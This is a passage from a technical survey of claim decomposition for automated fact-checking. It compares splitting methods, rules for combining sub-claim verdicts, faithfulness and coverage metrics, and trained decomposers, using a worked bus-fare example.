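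Another test added the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim. MiniCheck's accuracy on the unsplit texts dropped from 80.0 to 55.5, and splitting them then raised it by up to one point. This is weaker evidence because the longer texts kept the original claims' labels. An added sentence could contain something unsupported, which would make the label "supported" wrong for the longer text.

### Evidence for each part

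Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much it helps to give each sub-claim its own evidence. They collected 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

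A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In the unsplit condition, it received the rumour and all its evidence. In the other conditions, it also received the sub-claims, either with the full evidence repeated after each one or with only the sentences marked for that sub-claim. Some prompts included sub-claim labels from the annotators or from an automatic labeller. Balanced accuracy in the unsplit condition was 0.607.

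| Labels in the prompt | Evidence repeated for every sub-claim | Evidence matched to each sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.626 | 0.622 |
| True labels from annotators | 0.612 | 0.656 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Labels predicted by a smaller trained network | 0.440 | 0.596 |

When the evidence was repeated, even true labels barely helped, and predicted labels scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With matched evidence, Qwen's predicted labels scored only about one point lower than the true ones. Akhter and colleagues conclude that matching evidence to sub-claims is the main obstacle to making decomposition work.

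A deployed pipeline would probably gain less from matching. The annotators chose sentences that justified the correct label, so the matched evidence reflects some of their judgement, and a search engine would choose less well. The runs with predicted labels also used a smaller test set, and their results varied more. The finding about repeated evidence is easier to apply because many simple pipelines repeat evidence. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, adding sub-claims without labels or matched evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

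Even with perfect verdicts on the leaves, balanced accuracy was only 0.656. If every split were sufficient and faithful, a simple rule would settle each rumour whose sub-claims all had a true or false label. The splits may have lost information, the language model may have combined the labels badly, or the annotators may have had different evidence from the people who labelled the rumours. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the model did all the combining. Akhter and colleagues leave fixed rules for combining labels to future work.

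They also found that accuracy on sub-claims poorly predicts accuracy on whole claims. The smaller network labelled sub-claims less accurately than Qwen, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57, but with matched evidence the two led to similar macro-F1 on whole rumours, 0.58 and 0.60. The network labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen, and Akhter and colleagues argue that abstaining does less harm than a confident mistake. But it also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, which makes it unsuitable for pipelines that need to find individual errors.

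### Learning how finely to split

The best size for a sub-claim differs between verifiers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measures size by atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. In the paper's tests, a version of Llama 3 with retrieved evidence was most confident at atomicity 0, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident at 2.

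Their method, dynamic decomposition, trains a small network to decide when to stop splitting. It starts with the whole claim and works as follows.

1. The network decides whether to split the current claim.
2. If it decides to split, a language model divides the claim in two.
3. The verifier judges both halves, and the program calculates its confidence in each, which is the difference between its probabilities for "true" and "false".
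4. The network receives a reward equal to the average confidence in the halves minus the confidence in the claim before the split.
5. The process repeats until the network has decided to leave every remaining claim whole.

The pipeline accepts the original claim only if the verifier accepts all the resulting sub-claims. Training changes neither the decomposer nor the verifier.

Confidence is used in place of accuracy because the new sub-claims have no labels. The two were strongly correlated in the tests (0.88), but confidence can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose a verifier gives the bus-fare sentence a 55% chance of being true, so its confidence is 0.10. If the split drops the causal link and leaves two well-documented facts with probabilities of 95% and 90%, the average confidence rises to 0.85. The network then receives a large reward for a split that loses the only doubtful part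 of the sentence. The experiments would rarely expose this problem because Lu and colleagues built their larger claims by merging separate facts, so there were few relations between facts for a split to lose.

For claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, accuracy was on average 0.12 higher than with the existing splitting prompts. For four-fact claims from ChatGPT, it was lower than with any of those prompts. With retrieved evidence, for example, it was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the existing prompts. Lu and colleagues think the results differ because the ChatGPT claims are harder for the verifier.

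Another possible explanation is that dynamic decomposition simply accepts more claims, which raises accuracy when most are true and lowers it when most are false. On four-fact claims, several of the existing prompts have exactly the same accuracy, 0.835 for ChatGPT and 0.392 for PerplexityAI. A pipeline that rejected every claim would have these accuracies if 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were false. Balanced accuracy would have helped to show whether dynamic decomposition also distinguishes true claims from false ones more reliably.

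### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose a decomposer keeps the causal link in the bus-fare sentence and produces four leaves. The verifier scores "the city cut bus fares" at 0.95, "the cut came in 2023" at 0.90, "ridership rose 20 per cent" at 0.90, and "the fare cut caused the rise" at 0.30. The last leaf is false. The table shows the result of applying each of five rules to these scores. A rule accepts the sentence if its result is above 0.5.

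| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | Reject |
| Product | 0.23 | Reject |
| Harmonic mean | 0.61 | Accept |
| Mean | 0.76 | Accept |
| Share of leaves scoring above 0.5 | 0.75 | Accept |

With the mean, the harmonic mean and the share, the three true leaves outweigh the false one. If the scores are reliable probabilities, the probability that all four leaves are true is between 0.05 (the sum of the scores minus three) and 0.30 (the score of the least likely leaf). So neither 0.61 nor 0.76 can be the probability that the sentence is true. An average can describe how much of a text is accurate, but it shouldn't be used to decide the truth of a claim that requires every part to be true.

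A low score lowers the harmonic mean more than the ordinary mean, but this effect weakens as the number of leaves grows. If one leaf scores s and the other n − 1 leaves score 1, the harmonic mean is n / (n − 1 + 1/s), which is above 0.5 whenever s is greater than 1/(n + 1). With three leaves, the mean is above 0.5 if the low leaf scores above 0.25. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 58 sub-claims from a Bing Chat answer, and with that many leaves the mean is above 0.5 even if one leaf scores 0.02. This may help explain why the pipeline with MiniCheck accepted 87% of supported answers after splitting, up from 23%, without much gain in balanced accuracy.

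The minimum and the product err the other way and reject true claims. The product is stricter because it falls as leaves are added. Eight leaves that each score 0.90 give a product of 0.43, so a pipeline with a fixed threshold of 0.5 rejects the claim even though each leaf would pass on its own. These errors are partly due to the fixed threshold, so a builder who uses either rule should set the threshold on labelled claims of similar length.

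*MedSNIP* (2026), a study of medical fact-checking, shows that the combination rule can also distort research results. It compares atomic facts with longer snippets under five rules, which predict "false" if, respectively, any unit is false, at least two are, a majority are, all are, or the first one is. Snippets did better in most settings, but the rule changed the size of the advantage and sometimes its direction. Readers can therefore learn little from a published claim that one way of splitting is better unless they know which combination rule was used.

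*TRUST Agents* avoids averaging by evaluating the logical formula that its decomposer returns. If the program can't parse the formula, it takes a majority vote, which lets two true parts outvote a false one. The program also treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B". This makes "if the city cuts fares, ridership will rise" true whenever the city doesn't cut fares, which is rarely what a speaker means. Treating the claim as unresolved would be safer in both cases.

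### Parts that depend on one another

The leaves of the bus-fare sentence are not independent. If the fare cut caused the rise, both events must have happened, so the score for the causal leaf should already include any doubt about them. Multiplying all four scores counts that doubt twice.

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents belief-tree propagation, which uses the logical relations between statements to calculate how likely a claim is to be true. It relies only on a language model's own judgements, without outside evidence. The claim is the root of a tree, and the model adds parts of the claim, premises for or against it, or corrected versions of it below the root. The program asks the model how likely each statement is to be true, then calculates the probability of the root from all the answers.

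In one example, the root claim is that water on top of Mount Everest, where air pressure is low, freezes at −40°C. The model splits this into a claim about pressure and a claim about freezing, and wrongly gives the freezing claim a score of 0.9. It then generates the premise that lower pressure reduces the boiling point, not the freezing point, and gives it an equally high score. Since the premise contradicts the freezing claim, the two scores can't both be right, and the calculation lowers the probability of the freezing claim.

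The method interprets each score by how often GPT-3.5 gives scores in that range to true and false statements, which Hou and colleagues measured on labelled biographies. True statements received a score of 0.9 or more 65% of the time, and false ones 32% of the time, so a score that high only doubles the odds that a statement is true.

For a split, the method assumes that the parent is true exactly when all its parts are. If the parent is false, every combination with at least one false part is equally likely. Suppose the model also gives the whole bus-fare sentence a score of 0.60. With the published frequencies and even prior odds, the calculation combines this with the four leaf scores as follows:

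support if the sentence is true = 0.10 × 0.65³ × 0.05 = 0.00137

support if it is false = 0.15 × (0.97³ × 0.15 − 0.65³ × 0.05) / 15 = 0.00123

probability that it is true = 0.00137 / (0.00137 + 0.00123) = 0.53.

If the causal leaf had scored 0.90 instead of 0.30, the result would be 0.72. The low score reduces the probability but does not prove the sentence false, because GPT-3.5 sometimes gives low scores to true statements. A rule that allows for verifier errors can therefore accept a sentence with a false part. With a more reliable verifier, the same calculation would give the low score more weight.

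The tree links parents to their parts but not the parts to each other. When the bus-fare sentence is false, the calculation gives equal weight to the impossible case in which the fare cut caused the rise but never happened. A builder could avoid this by placing "the city cut fares" below the causal claim, which entails it.

The method also assumes, without testing, that splits are sufficient and faithful. On science answers from FELM, Hou and colleagues measured how often each approach rated a randomly chosen false statement as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Asking GPT-3.5 directly scored 75.5%, and the full method scored 79.1%. Splitting alone scored only 67.9%, while adding corrected versions alone scored 77.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing a statement with alternatives.

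### When to check the whole claim, the parts or both

Checking the whole claim is the better default when the claim is a single sentence, the verifier is strong and the evidence fits in one prompt. This is especially true when the claim depends on a cause, a comparison or a chain of descriptions. MiniCheck's results on WiCE and Zheng and Lee's tests both support this.

Splitting makes more sense for answers of several sentences, for weak verifiers, and when the evidence for different parts is in different documents. It is also necessary when the output must show a reader or a correction tool which part is wrong. Hu and colleagues' results suggest using no more sub-claims than there are sentences, and Akhter and colleagues' results suggest searching for evidence separately for each sub-claim. If a claim is true only when all its parts are true, one clearly false part should be enough to reject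 it.

Checking both the whole claim and its parts costs more but catches more kinds of errors. Checking the whole can reveal a missing causal link, and checking the parts can reveal a wrong date that a reader of the whole would overlook. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that does both. Two language models answer fixed questions about the claim, and the system can confirm it only if its parts hold. The system also can't confirm a claim that both models rate as doubtful overall. To save money, it skips a slower third model when the first two both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. When a claim's parts receive conflicting verdicts, such as a correct attribution with a false cause, *CoVer* (2026) bases the final verdict on the original claim and all the evidence.

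Suppose checking the parts lets through 11% of false claims and checking the whole lets through 20%. If the errors are independent, 2.2% of false claims pass both checks. If each check also rejects 5% of true claims, requiring both to pass rejects nearly 10% of true claims. Two checks by the same model will often share errors, so the reduction in false claims that pass is likely to be smaller, and using different models should help.

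Disagreement between the two checks also helps find the fault. If all the parts pass but the whole fails, the split may have dropped something, and a person or another model should compare the parts with the original sentence. If a part fails but the whole passes, either the decomposer changed the meaning of that part or the check of the whole missed a detail.

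## Checking the parts against the original text

A conflict between the verdict on a claim and the verdicts on its parts appears only after the pipeline has searched for evidence and judged them all. A builder can test the split earlier and with less work by comparing the sub-claims with the text they came from.

### A procedure for testing a split

1. Entailment test: check that the original text entails each sub-claim.
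2. Coverage test: join the sub-claims with "and", and check that the result entails the original.
3. Stand-alone test: read each sub-claim without the original, and check that it still refers to the same people, places and times.
4. Repair: rewrite, add or remove sub-claims, then run all three tests again.

The entailment test checks faithfulness, and the coverage test checks sufficiency. These tests address three of the four error types that Hu and colleagues found (altered meaning, omitted context and ambiguity), but not over-splitting.

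When the bus-fare sentence is split into "the city cut bus fares in 2023" and "ridership rose 20 per cent", both sub-claims pass the entailment test. But the split drops the "because", so the two together don't entail that the fare cut caused the rise, and the split fails the coverage test. The sub-claims also fail the stand-alone test, since neither names the city and "ridership" could refer to trains.

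To repair the split, the decomposer takes the city's name from the headline and adds "the fare cut caused the rise". It might also change the other sub-claim to "bus ridership rose 20 per cent in 2023". But the original gives a year only for the fare cut, so the new wording fails the entailment test on the second run. All three tests need to run again after a repair because it can break something that worked before.

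The causal sub-claim doesn't stand alone either, because a reader has to know which cut and which rise it refers to. Written out in full, it becomes "the city's 2023 cut in bus fares caused bus ridership to rise 20 per cent", which restates the original sentence.

The simplest repair for a sub-claim that fails the entailment test is to delete it. Deletion restores faithfulness, but it never improves coverage and may reduce it. For example, if a decomposer turns "the update might fix the bug" into "the update fixes the bug", deleting that sub-claim leaves nothing to check.

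Some systems, including VeriTrail, split sub-claims repeatedly, and each round needs the same tests. It isn't obvious when to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which a program could keep splitting until it reached "California exists". The paper therefore leaves the size of sub-claims out of its evaluation.

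### Measures of faithfulness

*DecompScore*, from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, adapts FActScore to measure the quality of a split. It checks each sub-claim against the original passage instead of Wikipedia and scores a method by the average number of supported sub-claims per passage. The score measures only faithfulness. The two-part split of the bus-fare sentence scores 2, and adding "the city has buses" and "ridership changed" would raise the score to 4 without restoring the cause. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, also objects that a model could score high by paraphrasing the same facts repeatedly.

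Reporting the share of supported sub-claims removes the reward for length but doesn't penalise omissions. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) reports this share for five sets of sub-claims, and all five fall between 95.7% and 96.8%. Because every method scores this high, the measure is little help in choosing between them.

Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment measure is also a share, but their judging model receives the surrounding sentences and the user's question as well. They tested four extraction methods on Bing Chat answers. One, the DnD prompt from *DNDSCORE*, splits a sentence and rewrites the parts in one step. It scored 89.1%, compared with 96.6% in its developers' own evaluation. The texts and judging models differed, so percentages from different papers are not comparable.

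### Measures of coverage

To measure coverage, Metropolitansky and Larson have a language model list the separate pieces of information in a sentence, which they call elements, and mark each one as verifiable or not. They then use another prompt to check whether the extracted sub-claims state or suggest each element. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the elements are that the flag is iconic, that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. A good split covers the two numbers and leaves out "iconic", which nobody can verify.

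The table compares Claimify, the paper's own system, with DnD, VeriScore and SAFE. SAFE is a 2024 system that extends FActScore's splitting prompt and then rewrites the sub-claims.

| Method | Sub-claims that the source entails | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
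| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore has the best entailment score but misses 44% of the verifiable elements, so a builder who measured only entailment would not notice these omissions. The coverage figures come from the 81% of sentences where the model and human annotators agreed on whether there was anything to verify. Coverage may be lower on the rest, which are probably harder.

Element coverage tests sufficiency for the verifiable part of a sentence if the list of elements is complete. For the bus-fare sentence, the list would have to include the causal link. Listing elements also splits the sentence, so a model that drops "because" from the sub-claims could drop it from the list too. Even if the link is listed, the measure counts a verifiable element as covered when the sub-claims merely suggest it. Mentioning a fare cut next to a rise in ridership suggests that one caused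 the other, so the lossy split could still receive a full coverage score. Builders who use this measure should count a causal link as covered only when a sub-claim states it.

Huang tests sufficiency more directly. DecMetrics combines three scores.

- Completeness is the probability, according to a trained model, that the merged sub-claims entail the original.
- Correctness is the fraction of sub-claims that the original entails, so it measures faithfulness.
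- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program puts two sub-claims in the same cluster if either entails the other, then computes −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of sub-claims in cluster C.

The trained model scored 99.1% on DecMetrics' own test data, but the way Huang made that data limits what the score means. A language model split Wikipedia summaries repeatedly, and a language model then checked the results. Huang made the negative examples for completeness by removing some of the sub-claims from splits. The model therefore learned to detect missing parts, but it may never have been trained on a split that has all its parts but lacks a link between them. If the splitting model dropped a "because" and the checking model missed the error, the split would count as a good example. The trained model also did worse than ordinary entailment models on two standard datasets, scoring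 83% against about 95% on one and 72% against about 94% on the other.

Semantic entropy can lower the score of a correctly repaired split. The two-part split of the bus-fare sentence forms two clusters, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Adding the causal sub-claim, which entails both of the others, merges everything into one cluster and reduces the entropy to 0. Huang trains a decomposer using the sum of the three scores as a reward, weighted equally by default. The repaired split can score at most 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while the two-part split scores 1.69 plus its completeness score. Training therefore favours the two-part split whenever the model rates its completeness above 0.31.

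### Comparing a split with a reference

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, compare sub-claims with a reference split, usually one that a person wrote. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The score, Semantic-F1, has two components:

precision = average similarity of each sub-claim to its closest reference

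recall = average similarity of each reference to its closest sub-claim

Semantic-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This metric improves on counting shared words, which gives no credit for paraphrases. But it measures neither faithfulness nor sufficiency, because its formula doesn't include the original text. A deployed pipeline also has no reference split to compare against, and when a reference is faulty, splits with the same faults score well. One of the benchmarks consists of sentences split at "and", "but", "because" and "so", and 72% of its sentences contain "because". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.993 on it, but could have lost the causal link in most sentences and still scored that high.

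Whether a split keeps a causal claim can depend on whether the writer used a conjunction or a verb. Tran and colleagues explicitly instruct their decomposers to turn "A because B" into A and B, which drops the causal link. Their paper also gives an example with causal verbs, a claim that a gene variant increases two proteins' harmful effects, "delaying" or "causing" the loss of certain nerve cells. In that case, the split keeps the effect on the cells as its own sub-claim.

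CREDENCE also has a repair loop, which applies three checks that need no reference. A grammatical parser looks for sub-claims with more than one clause. Pattern matching and a name-recognition program check that every name, date and number from the original appears in some sub-claim. The third check looks for near-duplicates. If a check fails, fixed rules split the sub-claim, insert the missing name or delete the duplicate. If that isn't enough, a language model rewrites the list once.

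The two-part split of the bus-fare sentence can pass all three checks even though it loses the causal link. In a similar example from Tran and colleagues, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes two sub-claims that pass the checks for clauses and names. They note that the sub-claim about the website lacks a time, but they don't mention the missing cause. If a careful decomposer kept "ridership rose because the city cut fares", the parser would flag it for having two clauses, and the default rules would try to split it again. "The fare cut caused the rise" would pass because it has only one clause. Builders who need causal claims should turn off the software's setting for splitting at "because".

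Tran and colleagues prove that, with a perfect parser, the rules never increase the number of clause boundaries and always finish. In practice, a second pass improved none of 8,800 examples. These guarantees cover only grammar, so the loop can finish with every check passed even though the meaning has changed. The language model's rewrites have no such guarantee, and on one benchmark about 4% of them created new compound sentences.

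Tran and colleagues report that their splitting raised fact-checking accuracy on all five datasets, with the largest gain on scientific claims, from 54% to 80%. The result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the rule for combining verdicts on the parts both as a majority vote and as rejecting a claim if any part is refuted. About two thirds of the scientific claims are false, so a stricter rule could raise accuracy even if the splitting didn't help.

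### Sub-claims that need their context

People often disagree about whether a sub-claim can be understood alone. Metropolitansky and Larson instead test whether the missing context would change the verdict. A language model rewrites the sub-claim with as much context as possible. The program then searches for evidence on the original and expanded sub-claims and assigns each a verdict. If the verdicts differ, the sub-claim needed the context.

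In one of their examples, a podcast guest called John Smith supports government regulation of electric vehicles. The sub-claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and the verifier would then reject it. By contrast, "the court" that halted the 2000 Florida recount can only be the US Supreme Court, so leaving it unnamed does no harm. The test also covers the evidence, because a verdict can be right by accident. "Miller has been described as an architect" might be accepted because of evidence about a building architect, when the original claim was about the architect of an immigration policy.

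With Google searches, 80.6% of Claimify's sub-claims had acceptable results, compared with about 78% for each of the other methods. Lost context probably accounts for only part of the remaining fifth, because differently worded searches can return different pages for other reasons. The test also needs evidence, so it is better suited to choosing a decomposer than to screening each split.

Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies advanced in both fields or that each advanced in one. Claimify extracts nothing from such a sentence unless readers would probably agree on one meaning, even if other parts of the sentence are clear. It rejected between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model. Without this step, the coverage score, which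 reflects both including verifiable elements and leaving out unverifiable ones, dropped from 83.7 to 75.9.

The rule avoids checking something the writer may not have meant, but it leaves the whole sentence unchecked. A pipeline should report the sentence as unchecked, since omitting it from the score would make the text look better supported than it is. Claimify can also miss ambiguity caused by missing information. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" gives no period, but no phrase in it has two readings. The rise in bus ridership has the same problem.

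Adding context to a sub-claim gives the verifier more to judge. A chatbot biography in *DNDSCORE* wrongly describes the film director Quentin Tarantino as influential in the 1930s. The sub-claim "He was a director" is true but doesn't include his name. Adding context turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. Wanner and colleagues therefore give the verifier both versions and ask it to judge only the short one, using the long one as context.

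Compared with judging the short sub-claims alone, this changed 17% of verdicts, almost all from false to true. Resolving "he" and "she" explains part of this, but a verifier that accepted the context without checking it would produce the same pattern. Wanner and colleagues count changed verdicts, not correct ones, so their figures can't separate the two effects. In one of their examples, the context gives a Mexican wrestler another wrestler's name. The verifier correctly accepts the short claim that he began his career, but the wrong name goes unreported. With the bus-fare sentence as context, it would similarly accept "ridership rose 20 per cent" without checking why it rose.

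*TriQua* (August 2026) keeps the context attached but judges it too. A simple fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France, has population of, 64.5 million". Qualifiers add conditions, here the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. If the fact as a whole is unsupported, the verifier marks which component is wrong. Causes are among the permitted qualifiers, so the bus-fare sentence could become two facts:

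- the city, cut, bus fares (time: 2023)
- ridership, rose by, 20 per cent (cause: the cut in bus fares).

The date needs its own fact because a qualifier can't modify another qualifier. If only the cause is unsupported, three of the four components are correct and the sentence scores 75%.

On long answers about varied subjects, a judging model found that the source entailed 98.5% of TriQua's facts, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for a system that uses bare three-part facts. These figures measure faithfulness. The evaluation also tests whether facts stand alone, but it doesn't test coverage, so a decomposer that omitted the cause would lose no points. When the verifier already had the evidence, TriQua beat the other splitting methods overall, but checking the unsplit claims scored higher than TriQua, by only 0.3 points of F1 with the largest model and about four points with a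 smaller one.

### What a claim takes for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928" presupposes that there were Oscars in 1928, but the first ceremony was in 1929. The coverage test doesn't require a separate sub-claim that there were Oscars that year, because the claim that a film won one already entails it. A verifier might then look for Indian winners without checking the date of the first ceremony.

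The problem is worse for pipelines that split claims into questions. "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" assumes that one did, so it calls for a title as the answer. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use a language model to rewrite such questions in steps: was there an Oscar in 1928, if so did a Bollywood film win it, and if so which one? A reasoning model then judges the claim using these questions and the evidence. In the bus fares example, "Did ridership rise 20 per cent?" should likewise come before "Why did ridership rise 20 per cent?".

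Roy Dipta and Ferraro report improvements of two to five points, but most of the gain comes from using questions at all. On a set of biomedical claims, removing presuppositions raised balanced accuracy by 0 to 1 point over ordinary questions, depending on the prompt. On Wikipedia claims from WiCE, it changed the results by −1.8, −0.3 and +0.5 points. It may be that few of these claims contain a false presupposition, in which case the average is a poor measure of how well the method handles those that do.

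Roy Dipta and Ferraro also measured coverage by having a language model check whether the questions addressed the sub-claims in WiCE, and found that they covered about 89%. But GPT-3.5 wrote those sub-claims, so if it left out a relation between two facts, this measure wouldn't show that the questions had left it out too. The researchers did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

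### Training a decomposer to split well

Two methods from 2026 base their rewards partly on whether the final verdict is correct, while the dynamic method of Lu and colleagues rewards only the verifier's confidence.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, first train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a much larger model's splits. Before writing sub-claims, the smaller model finds the verifiable content, adds missing context and lists relations such as cause, time and comparison. It then produces several splits of each training sentence and learns to prefer those with higher rewards. The reward is the sum of a format score, a verdict score and a score from a checklist that another language model applies to each sub-claim. The checklist covers problems such as missing qualifiers and invented additions.

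One version of the verdict score is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's scores for the sub-claims and y is 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 if not. For example, the verifier might score the fare cut at 0.95, the rise at 0.90 and the causal link at 0.30.

| Split | Score if the sentence is supported | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the causal link | 0.87 | 0.60 |
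| Drops the causal link | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Dropping the causal link lowers the reward a lot when the sentence is false but raises it slightly when the sentence is true. With these scores, keeping the link gives a higher average reward only if more than about 22% of such training sentences are false and their labels reflect the causal link. The training sentences come from Lu and colleagues' dataset of merged biographical facts, which contains few causal links. A lost link might count as a missing qualifier on the checklist, but the checklist is applied to one sub-claim at a time and has no item for whether the sub-claims together cover the original sentence.

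The trained model averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8 across six test settings, about two points above VeriScore's prompt and six above FActScore's. With the same instructions but no training, it scored 69.2, slightly below VeriScore's prompt, so listing the relations was not enough to improve verdicts on these tests. Magomere and colleagues also report high human ratings for the sub-claims.

In *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), a model writes questions about a claim, answers them from a document and gives a verdict. Seven rewards score the format, the verdict, the number of questions, their variety, their coverage, whether each one is necessary, and their quality. For the coverage reward, a second model is given only the claim and the answers and has to work out the correct verdict.

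This comes closer to testing sufficiency than the checklist does, but it only tests whether the answers lead to the right verdict on one claim. If the bus-fare sentence is true, answers about the fare cut and the rise may be enough for the second model to guess "supported", and the split then gets the full reward without a question about the cause. The omission lowers the reward only when the causal link is false. With two possible verdicts, the second model can also guess correctly by chance.

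To measure necessity, the program removes each answer in turn and checks whether the second model's verdict changes. Roy Dipta and colleagues adopted this test after a model that rated the relevance of questions scored almost all of them at about 0.9. But when a claim has one wrong detail, questions about the true details count as redundant and get only half credit. This scoring encourages finding the deciding error rather than covering the whole claim.

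The quality reward, as defined, creates another problem for causal claims because it gives nothing to a question that the document can't answer. If a report describes the fare cut and the rise but never discusses the cause, asking about the cause shows that the sentence is unsupported, but the question gets no quality reward. A pipeline needs such questions to distinguish unsupported claims from supported ones.

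Roy Dipta and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version matches models about four times its size. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3 on datasets like those in its training and 69.8 on others. The drop of more than 16 points suggests that builders should test such a decomposer on the claims it will receive. Balanced accuracy measures only whether verdicts are correct, so it doesn't show how often a correct verdict came from an incomplete set of questions.

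### Whether the tests agree with people

Most of these tests depend on language models, which can make the same mistakes as the decomposer. Some developers compared their tests with human judgements.

| Test | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify's entailment prompt | 80 sub-claims | 94% |
| An existing entailment model, used in two ways | The same 80 sub-claims | 60% and 85% |
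| Claimify's lists of elements | 80 sentences | 95% met all the quality criteria |
| Claimify's coverage labels | The same 80 sentences | 97% |
| CREDENCE's parser check | 200 sub-claims | 94% of its flags were right, and it found 90% of the faults |
| Semantic-F1 | 82 pairs of splits | It preferred the same split in 55% |

The entailment prompt is clearly better than the older model, but its 94% agreement with people is weak evidence that it can find bad sub-claims. By the prompt's own estimates, the source entails about 96% of sub-claims on average across the four methods, so a test that passed every sub-claim would agree with people about as often. A sample of 80 would contain only about three bad sub-claims, too few to show how reliably the prompt finds them. The difference between Claimify's 99.0% and VeriScore's 99.2% is also far smaller than the prompt's error rate.

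Claimify's developers made these judgements themselves. They labelled the sub-claims for entailment without seeing the model's answers, so that comparison is more trustworthy than if they had reviewed its answers. For Semantic-F1, separate annotators gave the preferences, and the result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

*TriQua* compares two judging models, which found misused qualifiers in 1.3% and 1.1% of cases on one dataset. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.41. At such low rates, this means the two models agreed on only about a quarter of the cases that at least one of them flagged. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that either model can pick out the faulty sub-claims.

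When most splits are good, a random sample will contain few faults. A builder can learn more about the coverage test by damaging good splits on purpose, for instance by deleting a causal sub-claim, and counting how often the test detects the damage.

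## Checking that premises are enough to establish a conclusion

A system that proposes premises for a conclusion needs a test of whether those premises are enough to establish it. Searching for evidence only tests whether the premises are true, and a test of faithfulness doesn't apply because good premises often contain information that the conclusion doesn't. If the system also proposes premises for those premises, it needs the sufficiency test at every step.

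### Entailment trees and backward search

An entailment tree shows how a conclusion follows from known facts through intermediate conclusions. Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, explains a tree for the hypothesis that human hunting causes sloths to go extinct. The first step combines two facts into the general rule that hunting can drive animals to extinction by shrinking their populations. The second adds the fact that a sloth is an animal, which gives "Hunting sloths can cause sloths to be extinct", and the third adds a fact about humans, which gives the hypothesis. The hand-written trees of Dalvi and colleagues have 3.2 steps on average.

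*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) presents TreeWise, a program that builds a tree backwards, starting from the hypothesis.

1. It retrieves passages from a source such as Wikipedia. If a single passage entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is proved.
2. It checks whether the hypothesis paraphrases an earlier one, and if so reuses the earlier proofs.
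3. A language model draws about 30 inferences from the passages.
4. The language model proposes about 40 sets of premises for the hypothesis, some of them based on those inferences.
5. The program removes duplicate sets.
6. A filter discards the sets that would not establish the hypothesis.
7. The program repeats the process for each premise in the remaining sets.

The search ends when it has used its budget of 80 nodes, or when no remaining branch could improve on the proof it has found.

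The sixth step tests whether the premises are enough to establish the conclusion, before the program has checked whether they are true. If an insufficient set passes, the program may find support for every premise and present a complete tree for a false conclusion. The search probably makes this more likely, because it favours premises that are easy to support, and vague truisms are the easiest.

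### RDTE, a test of single steps

Weir and colleagues argue that filters had improved little because researchers had no clear protocol for deciding when a step is valid. They therefore made this decision a separate task, Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment (RDTE). Each item consists of a question, a hypothesis that answers or helps answer it, and two or three premises. The annotator decides whether proving the premises would be enough to prove the hypothesis in the context of the question.

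The annotators rated each argument on scales from 1 to 5. The scales come mostly from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair set out three criteria in that field in 1977.

- Relevance is whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. Birds need oxygen to live, but the fact that they have wings is more relevant to whether they can fly.
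- Acceptability is whether a premise deserves acceptance, either because it is true or because both sides accept it. RDTE rates factual truth, and only for science questions, since few annotators would know an actor's year of birth.
- Sufficiency is whether the premises give all the grounds a person needs to believe the conclusion reasonably. This is looser than strict entailment.

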